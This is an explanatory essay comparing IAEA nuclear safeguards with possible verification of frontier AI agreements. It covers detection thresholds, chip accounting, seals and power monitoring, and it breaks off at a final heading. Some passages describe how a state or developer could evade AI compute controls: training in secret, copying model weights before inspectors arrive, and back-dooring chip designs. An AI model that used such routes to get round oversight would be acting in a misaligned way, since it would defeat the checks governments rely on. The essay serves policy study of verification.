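# Why frontier AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and what mandatory pre-release testing would require

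## Why dangerous technologies are inspected

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that checks whether states divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. States declare the uranium and plutonium they hold, and the agency's inspectors visit to measure them. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, collected almost 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

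No international body has the right to enter a data centre and examine a company's most capable AI model before the public can use it. When the US developer Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the company itself chose the roughly 40 technology firms and few other institutions that could have access. UN Today pointed out that it did so without a government mandate or international oversight. Sam Altman, who heads the rival developer OpenAI, said in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI, Just Security reports. Judging that comparison requires knowing why anyone inspects dangerous technologies when governments could simply promise not to misuse them.

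A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model can fall behind the frontier without changing. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, written for example as 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). Release means making the model available outside the company. A developer can offer the model through an online service and keep the weights private, or it can publish the weights, which nobody can then take back. Companies also use many models internally for months before any release, which is called internal deployment. Third-party evaluation is testing by people who neither work for the developer nor depend on it.

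Verification means checking that a party to an agreement keeps to it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification tools as ways to give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification is separate from punishment. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that the IAEA inspects and weighs evidence but cannot discipline a state. The agency reports to governments and the UN Security Council, which decide what to do.

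### From a rule to an inspector

A rule restrains a reluctant party only if someone else can detect a breach. This was obvious from the start with nuclear technology, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and nobody can tell from the building which one a state intends to make.

Legibility and inspectability make a breach visible. Legibility is how well an outsider can see and understand what is being done with a technology, and it comes from records, declarations and standard units. A state's stock of uranium, for example, has a weight in kilograms and an enrichment level, the percentage made up of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and both numbers mean the same thing in Tehran and in Vienna. Inspectability is whether an outsider has the right and the technical means to check what they are told.

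Iran shows that good records from before a war cannot replace inspections afterwards. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites. But in June 2026 the agency still could not inspect the facilities affected by the war, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). Iran had not told it how much of the uranium survived, or where it was. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim US–Iranian accord that month gave inspectors access, but two days earlier Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let them in. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, quotes Grossi as saying, "Intentions are not enough."

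The same two properties can be applied to an AI agreement, such as one that caps the compute anyone may use to train a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the checking into two jobs. Inspectors would have to confirm that the computing a party declares is what the party says it is, and that no large-scale computing goes undeclared, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Working out what thousands of chips in a data centre are computing is much harder than finding the building.

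A compute cap can be stated in units, but many of the rules people want for AI concern danger, which has no unit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, treats turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate task. Nuclear inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for instance, experts measured the neutrons given off by warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same on the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this example with the lack of any comparable measurement for AI. Uppsala University (2026) describes the difference as a shift from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous. The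 second question requires judgement, and two honest inspectors could disagree about the answer.

Inspection matters most between rivals. A government that slows its own AI industry while a competitor carries on may end up weaker and no safer, since the competitor's models can still cause harm. Baker and colleagues therefore expect that states may refuse to limit themselves unless they can check one another. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* adds that without verification, each signatory has reason to assume the worst of the others and to cheat in turn. On this view, inspections may catch cheating, and they also give an honest government evidence to show sceptics at home.

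The need for verification may be less absolute if, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues, a race to superintelligence resembles a trust dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side would rather see both hold back than win the race, and races only because it fears the other will. Verification would then only need to establish initial trust, which observed good behaviour could sustain. This is a reasonable point about motives, but it depends on each government believing that its rival sees the race the same way, which is hard to believe if it cannot observe that rival.

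### How likely detection has to be

Inspectors do not have to catch everything. Suppose a state gains G if it breaks a rule and nobody notices. If others do notice, it keeps nothing of the gain and loses L. With a chance of detection p, the average result of cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

and this is less than zero when

p > G / (G + L).

Suppose a state gains 10 units if it cheats undetected (G) and loses 50 if it is caught (L). The threshold is then a detection chance of 10/60, or one in six. At a 10% chance of detection, cheating brings an average gain of 4. At 20% it brings an average loss of 2, so a calculating state stays honest.

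A one-in-six chance of detection is low enough that inspectors can reach it by checking a fairly small sample. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and 68.6% over three annual audits, provided that the fault stays where it is.

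The threshold depends on the sizes of G and L, however. If G is 500 and L is still 50, it rises to 91%. Anyone who believes that the first country to build a vastly superior AI will dominate the rest is in effect assuming a very large G, and no sampling scheme will satisfy them. The formula also assumes that a cheat who is caught loses the gain. Inspectors can seal or remove a drum of uranium, but a trained model is a file, and the cheat may have copied it before they arrived. If the cheat keeps G even when caught, cheating is deterred only when p exceeds G/L. That is one in five in the original example, and if G is larger than L, even certain detection does not deter cheating.

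Someone also has to impose the penalty, L. Wasil recounts how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the IAEA's counterpart, suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding it in violation. Stricter measures then failed in the Security Council, where Russia, which backed Syria, holds a veto, so the penalty stayed small even though the violation had been detected.

L also shrinks over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier development while their stocks of chips keep growing. More chips make a secret advance faster, so the other side has less time to respond and deterrence takes more monitoring. In the model, cooperation is possible only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In Gan's worked example, the lagging country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and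 5.74 months by month 24. The agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring at month 18.9. Halving that cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. These dates depend on an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but the mechanism is more general. An inspectorate that is fast enough when a treaty begins can become too slow later, even if it works as well as before.

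### The objection of 1946

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the first official American study of the problem, concluded that a ban on atomic weapons that relied only on inspection offered no prospect of security. The five-member group that wrote it for Dean Acheson's State Department committee was unanimous. David Lilienthal chaired the group, and its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The study became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

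Some of their reasons were technical. Peaceful and military work share most of the same steps, so every stage from the mine onward would need control. Inspectors cannot look for a process whose principle they have never heard of, so the inspectorate must do its own research and know as much as the operators. They gave more weight to the people involved. They cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would take 300 inspectors, who would question individuals of every rank, and they doubted that able scientists would sign up for an "immense and dreary task" of policing. The worst problem was rivalry, because a nation that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong reason to start a secret programme.

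They proposed ownership by an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would itself mine the ore, run the production plants and conduct research on atomic explosives. Nations would keep the safer activities, under licence and with light inspection. The plan was attractive partly because it would simplify the inspector's job. If no nation may lawfully run an enrichment plant, any nation that runs one is in violation, and inspectors don't have to establish what it intends.

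The international authority proposed in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report was never created, and the IAEA later took up the inspection work that the report had considered hopeless. The agency's record only partly refutes the report. The treaty that IAEA inspectors serve lets the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals, so inspection has mostly restrained states that had already agreed to go without the bomb. The report was concerned about relying on inspection as the main restraint on leading rivals that were each building the technology, which is much closer to the position in AI.

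They still called inspection "a component, and a vital one", and their own Authority would have searched for illicit mining. The nearest AI equivalent of that Authority is a joint international laboratory with a monopoly on the most dangerous research, and Wasil observes that it too would need a way to detect unauthorised projects elsewhere. An inspectorate is therefore still needed, but the objection changes its design. Other measures have to reduce what there is to inspect, and the inspectors must keep up with the field. Keeping up may be the harder condition to meet for AI because of the gap in pay. Uppsala University puts the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior frontier engineers at $500,000 to $3 million.

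### When inspection helps the rival

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) deals with the risk that inspectors will see too much, whereas the worry in 1946 was that they would see too little. The paper tries to explain why arms control deals are rare even though arms races are expensive and both sides would be better off with a deal that preserved the balance between them at lower cost. Fear of secret cheating does not explain it, because a state can always dispel that fear by letting the other side look.

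Coe and Vaynman answer that inspection reveals more than whether a state is complying. In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough that the first state would not gain by arming covertly, which is a fuller version of the condition p > G/(G + L). But if the monitor learns too much about its rival's defences, it would do better to attack or rearm than to keep the agreement. An agreement that relies on inspection is therefore possible only if deterring cheating takes less monitoring than would give the monitor this incentive. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection had no such side effects, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

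The historical cases make the argument persuasive. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which foreign spies could count in the dockyards, but failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. But the United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and Iraq kept obstructing inspectors at his palaces and at the security office that both guarded him and hid the weapons work. The United States took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. Negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty first considered inspections anywhere at any time, which neither side could in the end accept. They settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor at one factory that could detect a banned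 missile without exposing the design of other missiles.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst where the controlled item is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian goods and close to other secrets. They cite cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. Frontier AI fits this description well, because the chips that train a model also serve ordinary customers, and the site holds weights and algorithms that competitors want. Inspecting AI also carries a risk that weighing uranium does not, since an inspector with full access to a model's weights could leave with a copy of the model. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. Gan's calculation leaves out the risk of exposing secrets because it counts only the resources that monitoring consumes.

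An inspectorate therefore needs a measurement that answers the agreed question and reveals as little else as possible, as the factory sensor did. The usual demand for maximum access is a mistake. A neutral inspector can help, and the Lowy Institute proposes Australia as a contributor to a multilateral body, arguing that a country without frontier laboratories has none to favour and no use for a rival's methods. But both sides must also trust that nobody has infiltrated the inspectors, and the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Baker and colleagues would shift some of that trust from people to devices that could check a data centre's workload while keeping the model confidential, but many of these devices had yet to be built when the team surveyed the options in 2025.

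## How the IAEA inspects nuclear material

Governments took 25 years to agree on what nuclear inspectors may look at. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a version of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for international ownership. He added a demand that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the existing weapons destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The commission endorsed the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

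President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. An agency would collect nuclear material from the powers that had it and distribute it for use in electricity, medicine and farming. The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, took effect on 29 July 1957. The agency never became an important supplier of fuel, but it kept the checks that were part of the plan. The Statute requires it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and also to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. These duties are awkward for one organisation to combine, but the promise of help gave countries without nuclear industries a reason to join.

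At first, nuclear safeguards, the agency's measures for accounting, measurement and inspection, covered only what it had supplied or what states chose to submit. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the first rules, from 1961, applied to small reactors, and the agency added reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, only in 1966. A state could accept inspectors at one reactor and build another nearby that they would never see. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this limited type.

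### The bargain of 1970

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, replaced this with a general obligation for most of the world. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In exchange, they keep the right to nuclear energy, and all parties agree to share the technology for it as fully as possible. All parties also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

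Under the treaty, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty does not require these five to accept inspection, but each has made a "voluntary offer" listing civilian material or plants, from which the agency chooses what to inspect. According to the IAEA, the offers were made partly because other countries feared that inspections would put their own nuclear companies at a commercial disadvantage. In these five states, inspectors try only to detect the removal of material from the plants they have selected. They do not look for secret plants, and they have no access to the arsenals. Any checks on the arsenals come from separate treaties.

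### What a state has to declare

Inspection starts with a comprehensive safeguards agreement between the state and the IAEA. The Board of Governors, the 35 governments that direct the IAEA's work, approved the model text, known as INFCIRC/153, in April 1971. The agreement covers all nuclear material, declared or not, in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere.

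IAEA safeguards have gaps. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to make fuel or to enrich, so it excludes ore in a mine. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows, such as a submarine reactor, after making an arrangement with the agency. States with very little material can sign a protocol that suspends most of the procedures. The original 1974 version exempted them even from inspections. The IAEA's Board recognised that version as a weakness in 2005, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about states that have refused to update it.

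Once the agreement is in force, the state reports all its nuclear material and describes each plant on a standard questionnaire. The description covers the plant's layout, the route material takes through it, the barriers around the material and how the operator accounts for it. Inspectors compare the building with the description and list the equipment the plant needs to run. The original rule required the description 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992 the agency has asked for it as soon as a government decides to build, because a half-built plant is easier to understand and fit with instruments than a finished one.

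The agency also uses the design information to decide how much its inspectors will see. It divides each plant into material balance areas, zones whose contents can be measured and whose entrances and exits can be monitored. If one step is a commercial secret, the state can ask for a special area around that step alone. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves, and do not need to watch the step itself. This partly addresses the fear that inspection will benefit a rival, and it works because uranium and plutonium do not disappear during processing.

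The operator does the daily accounting, recording every transfer and periodically taking inventory. A national authority collects these records and sends the IAEA reports that list plutonium and enriched uranium in grams and natural uranium in kilograms. The IAEA must then check whether the accounts are true.

### Measuring, sealing and watching

How inspectors check nuclear material on site depends on its form. At most reactors the fuel comes in separate assemblies that stay intact, so inspectors count them, read their serial numbers and use radiation detectors to check that they are real. At enrichment and reprocessing plants the material is a gas, liquid or powder, so inspectors have to weigh it and send samples to a laboratory.

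They rarely measure everything. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and a state needs 8 kg. It could empty four containers and fill them with something of the same weight. If inspectors measure 20 containers chosen at random, the chance that they miss all four is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.40,

so they catch the theft 60% of the time. The state might instead take half a kilogram from each of 16 containers. That is harder to notice in any one container, but a random sample of 20 now includes at least one of them 98% of the time. Inspectors therefore need a quick instrument that recognises an empty container and a precise one that notices a missing quarter, and they use the precise one on fewer items.

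A measurement of nuclear material is no longer reliable once someone opens the container, so inspectors attach seals that show tampering and install cameras that record movements. This lets them rely on last year's result without repeating the work, which the agency calls continuity of knowledge. Seals and cameras also make it harder for a plant to borrow material from another plant for the day of the visit, as do inspections at short notice and at random times. The IAEA lists such borrowing as a concealment method, along with dummy fuel assemblies, false records and obstruction.

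The IAEA's safeguards resources are modest. In the early 2020s the regular safeguards budget was about €150 million a year, plus voluntary contributions, and the agency had a few hundred inspectors. According to the IAEA, they had over 1,300 facilities and other locations to cover in 2024. The regular budget therefore averages a little over €100,000 per location, including spending on laboratories and headquarters staff. The agency says in a brochure that its funding has not kept pace with demand.

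### How much and how soon

To judge what size of theft matters, IAEA inspectors use the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. For uranium below 20%, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the material needs more work before it is usable in a bomb.

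They also need to know how quickly they must detect missing material. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished bomb components if it had already prepared everything else. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's principle that the time allowed for detection should roughly match this conversion time. The table gives the estimates beside the timeliness goals the agency traditionally applied at individual plants.

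| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
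| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Neither set of numbers is especially conservative. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. A state that removes plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making weapon components before the inspectors return. Monthly inspections still have some value, because a government planning a diversion cannot count on everything going right the first time. But inspectors may not detect a diversion of the most dangerous materials until the conversion is complete.

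In recent years the agency has moved from fixed goals for each type of plant towards a plan for each country. Analysts work out the routes by which the country could obtain a significant quantity. One route might combine used fuel from a declared reactor, secret reprocessing at a declared plant and a hidden workshop to make the metal. The analysts then set a required chance of detection for the steps along each route. The plan also depends on six factors, including the country's technical abilities and how well it has cooperated. The agency says these factors are objective and that it does not judge whether a government wants a bomb.

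### Balancing the books

The central calculation is the one a shopkeeper uses to find out whether stock has gone missing. Take a plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. Its books should show 90 kg at the end. If the stocktake finds 88 kg, then

material unaccounted for = 100 + 20 − 30 − 88 = 2 kg.

The 2 kg gap is a quarter of a significant quantity, but it could have arisen without theft. Scales and chemical analyses have errors, and some plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. The agency therefore compares the gap with the error it expects. If the combined measurements have a standard deviation of 2 kg, a gap of 2 kg or more will appear about one year in six even if no plutonium has been taken. If the standard deviation is 0.5 kg, chance would produce such a gap only about once in 30,000 years, and the operator has to explain it.

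A balance of zero proves little by itself, because the operator could take the 2 kg and claim to have shipped 32 kg instead of 30, and the balance would still be zero. So inspectors compare the shipper's figures with the receiver's, and the operator's measurements with their own.

Even with honest reporting, the method is limited because measurement error grows with the size of the plant. A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle. The agency has traditionally expected an uncertainty of about 1% at such plants, which in this case is a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

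If the agency accepts a false alarm in 5% of years, it has to set the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. If someone then takes 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to about 6%, well below the one-in-six chance that would deter a state with 10 units to gain and 50 to lose. The chance of an alarm would reach 95% only if someone took about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

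More frequent accounts help detect a sudden theft. In a month the plant handles about 667 kg, and 1% of that is 6.7 kg. Ignoring the errors in measuring what is still in the pipes, the loss of 8 kg in a single month would set off the alarm about a third of the time. But twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would give a plant with no theft a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Monthly accounts would also lose most of their advantage against a thief who took two-thirds of a kilogram a month. This is why the agency relies on cameras, seals and design checks at such plants as well as on accounts. A gap in the accounts matters less if inspectors have confirmed that there is no unwatched way out of the building.

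### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

After an inspection, the agency sends the state a statement of the results and, later, a statement of its conclusions. Analysts in Vienna combine the inspection results with the state's reports, satellite images and other information, and the agency publishes its conclusions about all states once a year. An inspector who finds a discrepancy first asks the operator and the government to explain it. Most discrepancies have innocent causes, and the agency would soon lose the cooperation it depends on if it started with accusations.

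If the state's explanation is inadequate, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement, and under the Statute it reports violations to the Security Council. Governments on both the Board and the Council consider their alliances when they vote.

### Iraq and the undeclared plants

Iraq exposed the worst weakness of the original system. It had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment.

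Iraq had also planned to exploit the gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that the agency was inspecting, but the war interrupted the work. Iraq's accounts of the fuel had been accurate up to then, so inspectors could not have learned from them that the government was preparing to divert it.

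The 1971 agreement had always covered undeclared material, so the agency already had the legal authority to look for it, but in practice it had concentrated on checking that declared material stayed where states said it was. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat 1991 as the end of a main stage in the development of safeguards. The agency then had to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors can verify that a drum's contents match its label but cannot visit every building in a country.

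The main fix was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it tells the agency about activities and materials that the older agreement left out, including uranium mines, some nuclear waste and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. Enrichment leaves traces that are difficult to clean up, so these samples can reveal that it took place in a supposedly ordinary workshop.

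If a state has the protocol in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or secret activity, the agency can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999. It can then reduce routine inspections at some plants, which rewards cooperative governments. But the protocol is voluntary, so the states that cause most concern can stay out. The IAEA counts 136 states with a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

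### North Korea, where the inspectors were right

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but put off its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and the two did not match. The chemistry suggested several operations over several years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted.

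The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to contain hidden waste. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council the next month, and the Council called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the plutonium programme under IAEA observation. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

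The detection succeeded, since a few samples exposed a false declaration within months. However, the inspectors could not force access to further sites, and the treaty allows a state to leave on three months' notice. Inspectors returned to part of the programme in 2007, and North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return, "if and when requested", among the agency's priorities.

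### Iran since 2025

Iran had reduced the agency's access before the war. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped giving early notice of new plants. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. They could still measure uranium at the declared enrichment plants, but they could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had, or rule out that some were running elsewhere.

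On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in 20 years, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. The Board cited Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

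Inspections partly resumed that autumn. In September Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume them. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that by November Iran had let inspectors into almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran. The Board then passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped all verification work. It resumed only at Bushehr, the country's working nuclear power station, where inspectors spent three days in June.

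The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Director General's report of 4 June, shows how little the agency still knew about Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The agency had measured all but 8 kg of that stock before the first attack. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Satellite images had shown vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but they could not show how much was inside. The agency also did not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant was, because it had cancelled its first inspection there when the war began.

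Iran's argument has some merit. In February 2026 it told the agency that after the attacks, and with more threatened, normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". This is a severe case of the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, since attackers could use a full report on the surviving uranium to choose targets. The agency replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Both sides may be sincere, but as long as they hold these positions, nobody outside Iran can verify where the material is.

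The Board's response has been slow. On 10 June it adopted a second resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The resolution recorded that the agency could not reach a conclusion for 2025 about Iran's previously declared material. The Board had still not decided when to send the Security Council the formal report on the breach it had found a year earlier, or what the report would contain.

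The interim US–Iranian accord that month did not return inspectors to the bombed sites. Grossi said then that the first task of any visit would be to check whether the agency's seals were intact and whether material was missing (Reuters, 2026). In October he was still asking for immediate access, now at the Security Council (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November he told the Board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented a return to the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to Iran's state broadcaster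 (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

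## Which nuclear inspection methods would work for AI

Inspectors who return to Iran's bombed sites will know what to look for because they measured most of the missing uranium before the war. AI inspectors would start without comparable measurements. They could still borrow some other nuclear inspection procedures, such as declarations, inventories, seals and short-notice visits, though some suit AI much better than others.

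Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looks for an AI counterpart to each. The study takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". It groups the tools by where the information comes from: the state's own reports, the inspectors' work, or other material such as news and tips from other governments. Krawec then looks for a counterpart in two areas, the development of models and the hardware they run on, and judges each tool on four criteria:

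- technical feasibility, meaning how complex the tool would be to build
- institutional feasibility, meaning whether it needs several countries or one could act alone
- political feasibility, meaning who would be willing and able to use it
- temporal feasibility, meaning whether it could start within a year or would take years or decades.

Many of the 24 tools depend on measuring nuclear material. Krawec expects only a few to inform policy soon, and discusses three examples, of high, medium and low feasibility.

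The high rating goes to the IAEA's Open Source Information System, a database that searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology. It adds new items twice a day and tags them by country and plant. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the items. An AI version could collect model announcements, research papers, patents and shipping records for chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

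Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than they have to, such as details of uranium ore concentrate exports, and can report more often. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. They could add figures on compute use, known cases of misuse and the results of outside audits. But developers would choose what to publish and could stop publishing it.

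A physical inventory listing is an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a plant. In the AI version, a data centre's operator would confidentially list its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec gives this method a low rating because no international body has the power to demand the list.

These ratings measure how soon someone could start, not how much an inspector would learn. A hardware list is technically simple, since a company knows what it has bought, and a treaty could create the missing authority. The database is easy to build because it needs no access, but for the same reason it would reveal little that a developer wanted to hide. The IAEA uses its database to cross-check declarations and measurements. An AI inspectorate would have little to check against its database until it had collected some of these.

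### Accounts, design, seals and samples

Material accounting would work well for chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to a registry that tracks each chip from the factory onwards. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because inspectors can count them. If a country receives 100,000 chips, exports 5,000 and scraps 1,000, it should have 94,000. If inspectors find 93,800, 200 are missing, and imprecise measurement can't explain the shortfall, as it might with plutonium. However, chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders will not detect smuggled ones.

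How much 200 missing chips matter depends on the rule. Suppose a treaty restricts models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. One chip would then perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach the limit in that time. With 200 chips it would take about 40 years. An inspectorate could therefore set a significant quantity for chips, but would have to keep revising it, because the compute needed for a given ability can fall faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb ever has. If better methods cut that compute to a tenth, about 3,200 chips would be enough to train an equally capable model in 90 days.

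Design information also has a partial counterpart, because the wiring of a data centre suggests what it could be used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model), so chips joined by slow cables can serve users but cannot train a large model. An inspector could check the cables without reading any files. If someone invented a training method that worked over slow connections, an accurate declaration of the layout would no longer show whether the data centre could train large models.

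Seals are less useful on computers than on drums of uranium. The contents of a sealed drum stay the same, but sealed chips keep computing, and someone can send a trained model out over a network cable without breaking the seal. Inspectors would therefore also need a trustworthy record of what the chips had done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* applies the IAEA's principle that tampering should leave evidence for a later inspection to find, so the devices that keep this record don't have to be unbreakable. Even a state with a specialist laboratory could hardly afford to alter thousands of chips one by one, though it might compromise a whole production run by putting a back door in the design.

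Environmental sampling is the weakest match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes monitoring power consumption as the counterpart, but a power meter shows only that a data centre is busy, and the signal ends when the machines stop, whereas uranium particles remain after the machines have gone. Patterns of computer activity can currently help distinguish training from inference, but the two may become harder to tell apart. Someone who trains a model in secret and moves the file elsewhere leaves no comparable trace, so inspectors would have to rely more on purchase records, insiders and intelligence agencies. Nuclear inspectors also use tips from intelligence agencies, but they can follow them up by taking a sample at the site.

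### Why plutonium is easier to inspect than a model

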